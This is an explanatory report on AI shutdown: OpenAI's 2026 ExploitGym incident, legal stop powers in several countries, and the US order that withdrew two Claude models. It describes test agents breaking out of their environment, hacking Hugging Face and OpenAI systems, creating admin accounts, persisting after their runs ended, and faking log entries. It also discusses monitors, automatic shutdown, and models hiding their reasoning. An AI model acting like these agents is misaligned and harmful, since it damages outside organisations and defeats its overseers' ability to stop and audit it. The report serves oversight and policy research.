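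Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, shows that the company still did not know which model had attacked it, or whether the model was hosted or open-weight. It could close the flaws, replace the stolen credentials and rebuild the affected machines without knowing this. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, estimates that the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

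Hugging Face's staff ended the intrusion, but they probably didn't cause all of the earlier drop in activity. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same time early on July 12, including those of all the main coordinators they had identified, but the researchers could not find out why. Their analysis supports Hugging Face's account that it cut off the remaining agents on July 13.

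The agents lost access to Hugging Face, but OpenAI's machines kept running them. Hugging Face couldn't switch those machines off and didn't know whose they were.

### OpenAI's alert and containment

OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's announcement. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected any of OpenAI's data. By then, OpenAI's own agents were attacking its research systems.

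At 12:03 on Sunday, July 19, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. Meanwhile, at 14:43, the agents were reading secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, 956 in all, including credentials for the same security tool's sensors. By 15:59 they had full control of a server, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs.

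OpenAI hasn't explained how its staff spent those five and a half hours. The alert concerned accounts, and staff connected it to ExploitGym only later, so for some of that time they may not have known which runs to stop.

In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six pods (small groups of programs that run together on a server) that the agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories the agents had used to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had made. Later that day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the test environments' outbound network access. It also paused its frontier models throughout its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause interrupted a lot of research unrelated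 to the attack, and OpenAI reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out on July 20 that they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and had seen the address of OpenAI's software store in its own investigation. OpenAI made its involvement public on July 21.

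### What was still running

By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family had been shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference related to the research model and the models derived from it. The technical report doesn't explain what was left to stop after July 23.

On July 28, OpenAI updated its first public statement (OpenAI, 2026) to say that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. The next day, staff shut down another checkpoint from the same family that they had missed. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training, and a developer can accumulate many. OpenAI says this one had little traffic and does not link it to any harm, but it was apparently still in use nine days after the main containment.

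Anything an agent has stored remains after the agent is stopped. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found login credentials that earlier agents had left in the software store, and used them to regain administrator access. Wijk and colleagues also describe agents that set up small programs to send information to other agents after their own runs had finished. Responders therefore had to clean or rebuild the affected systems as well as end the runs.

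### Where the time went

The table measures the stop time from July 8, when the agents regained internet access, because the attack on Hugging Face grew out of the runs that followed.

| Part of stop time | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | July 8, 00:06: agents reach the internet | July 19, 12:03: alert | 11 days 12 hours |
| Decision and order | July 19, 12:03 | July 19, 17:37: staff begin stopping runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
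| Execution | July 19, 17:37 | July 20: staff block the test and cut network access | At most about 30 hours |
| Verification and further shutdowns | July 20 | July 29: last known checkpoint shut down | About 9 days |

Detection took more than half of the roughly three weeks, or almost nine-tenths of the time if the July 20 containment counts as the end. Decision and order together took about 1% of the full period, although the agents did a good deal of damage in those few hours. The last row includes more than verification, because OpenAI had set out to stop a single test on July 19 but was by then shutting down a whole family of models. It hasn't disclosed when it decided to shut down the whole family.

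Counting from June 27 adds 11 days and points to a different failure. Detection worked that day, since staff received an alert and traced it to the right test, but they let the test continue. A pause then would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to find out what the agents were doing. When OpenAI did stop part of the system on July 5, the agents were back on the internet within three days.

Most of these times come from OpenAI alone. Its agreement with Wijk and colleagues covered June 26 to July 13 and excluded the company's response, so they did not check the July 19 alert or anything after it. They took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free in the analysis, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

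### The 30-minute limit and automatic shutdown

Before the incident, OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning models write as they work. The monitors covered many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. Simple detectors check every token the model generates and pass possible problems to slower, more thorough ones. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

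OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page security and research staff at any hour, who then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. An hour could therefore pass between detection and the pause, not counting any time before detection.

Under this rule, responders on July 19 would have had until about 12:33 to pause the agents, two hours before the agents were reading the stored secrets. But they would have needed to know what to pause. OpenAI is building tools that should help, by letting it halt tests across the company by the type of work, agent or task. The rule's effect on June 27 is less clear. The alert that day was genuine, but staff who regard hacking as normal in a hacking test might still have dismissed it as false.

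OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. By that estimate, the warning would have come by about July 10, roughly nine days before the actual one. The estimate is plausible but probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods with this incident in mind and then evaluated them on the same incident. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the estimate.

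These agents were also fairly easy to catch, since they wrote openly about cheating. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some by Anthropic, in which a model's written reasoning did not always reflect its real aims. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told the magazine that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

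The record of what an agent did can also be false. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries, all of them small tests by the agents, in about 7% of the records they reviewed. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors and graders use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Anyone who wants to confirm that an agent has stopped needs logs the agent can't alter.

OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown with no person involved. As an intermediate step, it is working on a system that pages staff and ends the test if they don't respond quickly. It repeated the plan in a September 2 letter to two House Democrats but did not give them the logs they asked for, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). By then, Congress was considering the AI Kill Switch Act. OpenAI has not announced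 a date for the automatic system or the error rate it would accept.

OpenAI is also writing down who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it. In this case, the authority to restart matters at least as much as the authority to pause, because the attack followed a restart.

### What carries over to a deployed model

OpenAI stopped the test agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the model on sale throughout, so the case doesn't show how long withdrawing a deployed model would take. OpenAI could cancel these tests without cutting off any customers, so five and a half hours may be an optimistic guide to how quickly a company would act on a model it sells.

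The public service also has protections that the tests lacked. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. These protections make a similar incident involving an ordinary customer's agents less likely, but they don't help anyone stop agents that have already got past them.

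A developer might be able to cut off a customer's agents faster than OpenAI stopped its own in July. Once the developer knows which account is responsible, it can block that account at its gateway, and the agents would not normally have administrator access to the developer's own systems. But finding the account could take longer. OpenAI and Hugging Face realized they had the same attacker because both had found some of the same credentials and one of OpenAI's own addresses appeared in the evidence. A victim of a customer's agents might see only rented servers, with nothing to show which developer to call.

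OpenAI staff took nine days, until July 29, to find the last known checkpoint from the research model's family, even though only a small number of employees used the model, all on systems the company controlled. A developer could also have trouble finding every copy of a deployed model. It should have a better list of the versions it sells than of its research checkpoints, since customers request them by name, but it would depend on cloud companies and customers to find the copies on their machines.

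## What governments can already order

Unlike OpenAI in July, a government seldom controls the machines that run a model, so it has to order a company to act. A few governments have passed laws that let them do this, and others have used older laws on exports, privacy or harmful content.

### Withdrawing a model from the European market

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the most direct legal power over a general-purpose AI model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can require a developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It has been able to enforce this power since August 2, 2026. The legal term is "request," but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

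The Commission can demand documents under Article 91. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a large-scale risk, its AI Office can test the model. *Article 92* requires the office to consult a board of member states first, and lets a panel of scientists prompt the test by raising an alert. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows testers to ask for the weights and the same access as the developer's employees. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging that would show what the testers did.

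The law doesn't require the Commission to complete these steps before a withdrawal. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, which reproduces the law as amended to July 27, 2026, the Commission can order safety measures against a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern," while a withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate." The Commission would still want strong evidence, because the developer could ask the EU's courts to annul the order. The developer would have to comply in the meantime unless a judge suspended the order.

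Under Article 94, a developer normally has at least 10 working days to respond before the European Commission acts, but the Commission can skip this step in urgent cases. It may also hold talks with the developer first, and if the developer offers safety commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding. The Commission says the AI Office treats such talks as its "first tool of choice."

The Commission has been able to act faster since August 10, when the July regulation came into force. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or the public interest, it can order interim measures on a prima facie finding, which requires only that the evidence appear at first sight to show a breach of the Act. These measures include preventing a developer from making a model available, and the regulation sets no minimum notice for them. A fine takes longer because the developer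 has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can ask to see the Commission's file.

No court is known to have tested the interim power. Its wording clearly covers a model that is about to go on sale, but a developer could dispute whether it covers one that customers already use. The developer could also challenge the regulation itself, on the grounds that the Commission adopted it under parts of the Act that deal with evaluations and fines, and that Article 93 doesn't mention interim measures.

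Any of these orders would apply only to the European market, and none would reach open-weight copies that Europeans had already downloaded.

### The Commission's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The enforcement team had 38 staff when it started work (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

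Euronews reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organizations (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In late November, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Several advocacy groups and researchers urged the Commission to use its full powers, up to removing models from the market.

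There is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 93. The Next Web cautioned in September that outsiders could not be sure, because the AI Office publishes nothing about it. A secret withdrawal is unlikely because customers would notice if a popular model disappeared, but the Commission could have obtained smaller restrictions in private.

The investigation also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that are only being tested. Lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption covers testing, and OpenAI says the model behind most of the July attack was never on the market. The exemption wouldn't protect a model already on the market, but if the Commission ordered one withdrawn, the developer might argue that it could still use the model internally for research.

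### Stop buttons and the duty to suspend

The AI Act also has rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess credit. A frontier model can be part of such a system. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. Under Article 26(5), a company that uses the system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The company must also tell the supplier and the national authority without undue delay.

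Neither duty applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an EU law amending the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley. It postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for standalone systems and August 2, 2028, for systems built into other products, according to the Data Protection Report (2026).

Perez points out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives the stop function to the people overseeing the system, and no public authority will be able to invoke it even when the rules apply. National authorities have a slower power under Article 79. If they find that an AI system presents a risk, they can order the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't comply, the authorities can take the system off the national market. National authorities gained their enforcement powers in August, but some countries still had to set theirs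 up.

A suspension under these rules would mostly affect one application, not the model behind it.

### American export controls and emergency powers

Congress has not passed a law for stopping a running AI system. The Commerce Department has instead used its power over exports. It can send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now requires a licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A letter does not need court approval and can take effect the day it arrives. One did so in June 2026 and led Anthropic to withdraw two Claude models.

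Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department judges the evidence itself, and Perez notes that the department disclosed no specific national security finding in this case.

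Both grounds are open to challenge. The law firm Mayer Brown says the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also treated use of the model over a network as an export, but the department took the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it doesn't have that power now. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from anywhere.

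A company that receives such a letter can apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. A lawsuit is difficult because the export control law exempts the department from most of the usual rules for challenging an agency's decisions. The company would probably have to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued on the first ground. Courts can take months to decide, so an order may have served its purpose before any judgment.

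The president could act more broadly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. An order could take effect immediately and might, for example, bar American companies from using a Chinese developer's service. The act would be poorly suited to stopping an American model that only Americans use.

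The act also exempts information and informational materials. Judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked the Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok. An AI developer could argue that the exemption covers the text a model produces. The government would probably answer that a model able to write working attack software is more than a publication.

### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

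Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, directs officials to work with developers on a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that the section on this framework doesn't authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." According to Perez, the order also doesn't specify who may halt a model already in use.

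The government delayed the general release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without a formal order. OpenAI showed officials what the model could do and, at their request, released it on June 26 only to a small group of partners it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI had made the model generally available by July 9, about two weeks later. According to Perez, the government's influence came from voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024 with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models. Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined them by May 2026.

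OpenAI publicly described the limited release as a short-term step and the best path to wider availability, though Perez says it complied under protest. It had good reason to comply, since Anthropic had withdrawn its two models two weeks earlier. Officials can arrange a voluntary delay quickly because they don't have to meet a legal standard of evidence, but the developer then has no order to appeal.

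In September 2026, the US president and executives of six AI companies signed a later agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It recommends internal controls and outside audits but doesn't mention stopping a model.

### Korea, China and Vietnam

Three Asian countries have laws that let officials order a stop. The table draws on the provisions that Perez reproduces.

| Law | Who can order a stop | Evidence or trigger | What the order covers |
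|---|---|---|---|
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Need to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The system |
| Korea's AI framework act, in force since January 2026 | The Minister of Science and ICT | An investigation finds a breach of the act | The violation, which can mean the service |
| China's measures on generative AI, 2023 | The relevant regulators | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious | The service |
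| China's measures on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026 | The relevant regulators | The same | The service |
| Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026 | The competent state agencies | A serious incident, when the agencies consider a stop necessary | The system |

Korea's older law looks like the fastest of these, because an agency head can demand an emergency shutdown without first investigating. The developer, user or provider must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the same law only lets the minister recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown function, so an agency could demand a shutdown from a company that has never built one. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no organization is dedicated to it.

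China's rules mainly control content and services. A company that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. Newer rules for AI that interacts in a human-like way require a company to limit or stop its service if it discovers a major security threat. Fines under those rules reach only 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000), so losing the service would be a bigger threat to a large company.

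Perez considers Vietnam's law the clearest in dividing responsibility between companies and officials. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Officials can order a suspension without waiting to see whether the company acts. During a transition period of 12 to 18 months, they can also suspend systems that were running before the law took effect if those systems risk causing serious harm.

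None of these provisions sets a fixed deadline for stopping a model. They also have no appeal procedure of their own, so a company would have to challenge an order under the country's general rules for contesting official decisions. An order is hard to enforce against a foreign developer with no staff or machines in the country, so officials may have to ask local internet companies to block the service.

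### Forty instruments, seven with a binding stop

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies, and found binding stop requirements in seven. Six are the EU's AI Act and the five Asian laws in the table. The seventh, California's AI Transparency Act, has a much narrower purpose. It requires a developer to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has altered the system so that it can no longer label AI-generated content as the law requires. The licensee must then stop using the system.

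Perez counted provisions that give someone the power to order a system or service interrupted, or that require a company to interrupt one or make interruption possible. He also counted orders to end a violation if obeying them might mean stopping the service. He left out measures against a single user and duties only to report or assess a problem. All seven are enacted laws, but some of their provisions, such as the EU's stop button rule, don't apply yet.

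The share of instruments that contain a binding duty to stop depends partly on how the instruments are grouped. The total of forty counts thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots separately, and none of them requires a stop. Counting them as one would leave 28 instruments and raise the share from 17.5% to 25%. The forty also include company policies and voluntary standards, which were never likely to contain a binding duty.

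Perez's findings about coverage don't depend on that choice. Only the laws of the EU, Korea and Vietnam provide for stopping a system in operation, and Article 93 is the only binding provision aimed at a general-purpose model. None of the forty covers the servers, chips or power supply.

The survey leaves out general laws that governments can apply to AI, such as export and privacy laws, which matter a great deal in practice. Perez's database has 241 incidents that ended in a stop, including some that involved aircraft and cars rather than chatbots. Government agencies or executives ordered 58 of these stops, courts ordered 41, and only 32 came from a technical control built into the system.

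### What national blocks do

On March 30, 2023, the president of Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to issue an emergency order for OpenAI to stop processing Italian ChatGPT users' data. The authority suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, and objected that the company didn't check users' ages. The order took effect immediately, and OpenAI blocked Italian visitors within about a day. OpenAI could have appealed to an Italian court, but it negotiated instead and restored access after adding privacy information, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training.

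In January 2025, the same authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it used personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days after its request, the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. By then the app had disappeared from Italian app stores, but DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model earlier that month, so people in Italy could still run their own copies.

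Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026 after people used it to make sexualized images of real women and children. Malaysia's regulator had first sent notices to X and xAI and found their responses inadequate. The three countries restored access after the companies promised or introduced stronger safeguards.

| Block | Time before the block | Length | What users could still reach |
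|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 10 days after a bug exposed some users' data | 28 days | ChatGPT through a VPN; Microsoft's Bing chatbot; apps built on OpenAI's models |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | 2 days after the authority's first questions | No end date set | At first, apps already installed; downloaded weights; copies hosted by other companies |
| Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | About 2 weeks after the images began to spread | 22 days | Grok through a VPN |
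| Grok in Malaysia, 2026 | 8 days after the first notice | 12 days | Grok's replies on X; Grok through a VPN |
| Grok in the Philippines, 2026 | About 3 weeks after the images began to spread | About a week | Grok through a VPN |

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's ChatGPT block and found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two business days, then recovered. At the same time, interest rose in tools for getting around the block, such as VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country. An Italian programmer quickly built a substitute called PizzaGPT, which sent users' questions to OpenAI's models through the company's service for software developers.

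The blocks gave regulators bargaining power over companies that wanted to keep their users. OpenAI changed its product within a month, and xAI restricted Grok's image editing while regulators elsewhere were also pressing it. DeepSeek had less to lose in Italy and made no similar deal to end the order.

None of the blocks shut down the models' servers, which continued to serve other countries. This leaves a large gap for agents, because they can run on servers abroad. If an Italian company runs an agent on a rented server in Germany, the agent's requests come from Germany, and a block on Italian visitors would not stop it.

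## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

On June 12, 2026, a US order about foreigners' access led Anthropic to withdraw two Claude models from all users worldwide that same evening, a much wider effect than those national blocks had. Anthropic, Amazon and at least one user recorded precise times, so this is the best-documented case of a government stopping a frontier model that customers were already using.

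The models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its restricted counterpart with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had released both on June 9.

### The clock on June 12

| Eastern time | Event | Relative to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company | 4 h 21 min before |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter | – |
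| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page lists both models as suspended | 3 h 29 min after |
| 9:01 p.m. | At least one user can still use Fable 5 | 3 h 40 min after |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon announces that it is revoking access in all regions | 4 h 5 min after |
| 9:59 p.m. | Anthropic's service rejects the same user's request for Fable 5 | 4 h 38 min after |

The 1 p.m. deadline would have expired at 2:30 p.m., and Anthropic left the models running. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* quotes a source at Anthropic on the deadline, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the letter arrived.

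Willison, a programmer, timed the cutoff with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The model answered just before 9:58 p.m., and the next request failed at 9:59. By then Anthropic's status page had listed the models as suspended for more than an hour, according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Other users may have lost access sooner, but Willison's test shows that a developer's announcement isn't enough to verify a stop.

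Willison's error message listed Fable 5 as unavailable and recommended Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Removing a model's name from a developer's router is quick and could produce an error like this. Anthropic probably spent much of the four and a half hours working out what the letter required. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realizing that the company would have to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

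### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, but it did not tell Anthropic to shut anything down. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the requirement covered a Canadian working in Chicago as well as a customer in Toronto. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties.

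The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A billing address shows roughly where a customer is, but not their citizenship. Business accounts are harder to check, because one account may serve thousands of employees whose nationalities the developer doesn't know. Anthropic could perhaps have built a service for verified Americans in a few weeks, but to comply immediately, on a Friday evening, it had to cut off everyone.

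The government got a worldwide shutdown without claiming the power to order one. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but a letter of this kind doesn't require their formal approval.

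### How the order reached the clouds

The Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, which passed the instruction on to Amazon. In a notice preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), Amazon told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. Other Claude models on Amazon's service kept working.

There is no public record of when the other two large cloud providers, Google and Microsoft, cut off Fable 5. They must have done so at some point, because Anthropic later promised to restore the model on both clouds. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list the model's arrival on June 9 but not its removal. Microsoft announced the model's launch on its Foundry service but did not later add a notice of its withdrawal. GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, suspended Fable 5 throughout its Copilot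 coding assistant on June 12 but did not give the hour. The 9:59 p.m. cutoff therefore applies to Anthropic's own service, and copies elsewhere could have stopped later.

Many customers were a further step away because they bought access through resellers. Vercel told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when the model would return. Netlify, which hosts websites and resells access to models, reported at 4:25 a.m. on June 13 that requests for Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). They had probably been failing for hours by then.

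Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and served the models to its customers, and its researchers had found the problem that led to the order. Yet after warning the government, Amazon appears to have kept serving Fable 5 until Anthropic asked it to stop a day later. Its private contract with Anthropic may not have allowed it to act sooner, or it may have thought the decision belonged to Anthropic or the government.

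Government users had no exemption at first. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, and federal agencies were among those that regained Mythos 5 two weeks later, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. This suggests that some agencies had lost it too. Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 remained available throughout.

The conditions for stopping the models were favourable. Anthropic objected publicly but obeyed, the models ran on machines that it or its partners controlled, and most customers could switch to an older Claude. If Anthropic had refused, officials would have had to go to court or approach each cloud company separately, and it is hard to say how long either would have taken. The case also provides no evidence about stopping downloaded or stolen copies, which Anthropic could not have shut down. The government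 did not claim that an attack was under way, and if one had been, even four and a half hours could have been too long.

### What customers lost

Programs that requested Fable 5 by name began to fail that evening, unless their owners had set up a fallback. Some platforms switched their customers to another model automatically. Cosmic moved agents to Opus 4.8, which the order didn't cover, and they kept working throughout the suspension. In *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, Cosmic reminded customers that these agents would stay on Opus 4.8 until someone switched them back.

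The disruption was probably mild for most businesses because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. As with Tay and Galactica, few had time to become dependent on it.

Losing Mythos 5 was more serious for the organizations that used it to find and fix security weaknesses before attackers could exploit them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened American allies' cyber capabilities. The government wanted to keep foreign adversaries from using the model for hacking, but its order also cut off defenders for two weeks.

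The order did not stop the cloud companies from selling Anthropic's other products. On June 29, while both models were still under export controls, Microsoft announced that Claude was generally available on Foundry, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026).

### The dispute over Amazon's warning

Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the workaround to White House officials on a call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reports.

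On June 12, Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the model had found a few minor weaknesses that were already known. On June 30, it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness. By then Anthropic had given the same tasks to other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had found the same weaknesses. Every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

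Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it also had outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender might ask. Other security experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same problem.

The government disagreed. It had the National Security Agency (NSA) review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient, according to Digital Today. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because none had reached the level of Mythos.

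The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic was judging what the bypass had produced, all of which weaker models could also produce. Officials were worried about what such a capable model might do for someone who got past its safeguards. Anthropic's tests can't rule that danger out, because a method that yields little from one body of code might yield more from another. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US and UK governments and outside firms had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a method that worked across a wide range of attacks. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one. Still, Amazon's report looks like weak grounds for withdrawing a model within hours, unless officials had evidence they haven't disclosed.

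The accounts of Friday's negotiations also differ. The source at Anthropic said that the 1 p.m. call included no details of the threat, and another source said the government had raised no objection when the company told it about the planned release. Officials said they had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Digital Today describes three calls with about six senior officials, during which Bessent told Amodei, "You’re making the wrong decision." According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused.

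These accounts agree that officials asked for a withdrawal before they sent the letter, and that Anthropic declined. They disagree about how much time and information the company had. If the deadline was 90 minutes, the offer to fix the problem meant little, because the fix that officials eventually accepted took more than two weeks.

The decision may also have begun before Amazon's warning. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cites a Washington Post report that the dispute started when Anthropic let more organizations use an earlier version. According to Herrera and Nolan, the administration had approved 111 additional organizations, and Anthropic later told it of about 50 more.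 The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If these accounts are right, the government took more than a day to go from first concern to formal order.

Several weeks earlier, officials had asked Anthropic to cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic complied quickly. Cutting off a single customer would not have solved the problem with Fable 5, which anyone could use.

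Anthropic publicly objected to the standard of evidence and the process. It argued that a narrow bypass should not be cause for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people." It said that applying the same standard elsewhere would halt nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have such gaps. But Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it did so under a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts.

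### Eighteen days to restore access

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic wanted to show that it had already dealt with the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged its first changes inadequate and asked for more, a US official told Axios.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign employees use the model again. Bove reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were on the list. Because the exemption covered these organizations' foreign employees, Anthropic didn't have to check each user's nationality. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under the original order.

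Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on June 30, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. GitHub restored it to Copilot the same day, according to a post reproduced by TraeAI (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers of the three large clouds regained access soon afterwards. The suspension on Anthropic's own services lasted between 18 and 19 days, nearly 100 times as long as the company took to comply with the letter that imposed the requirement.

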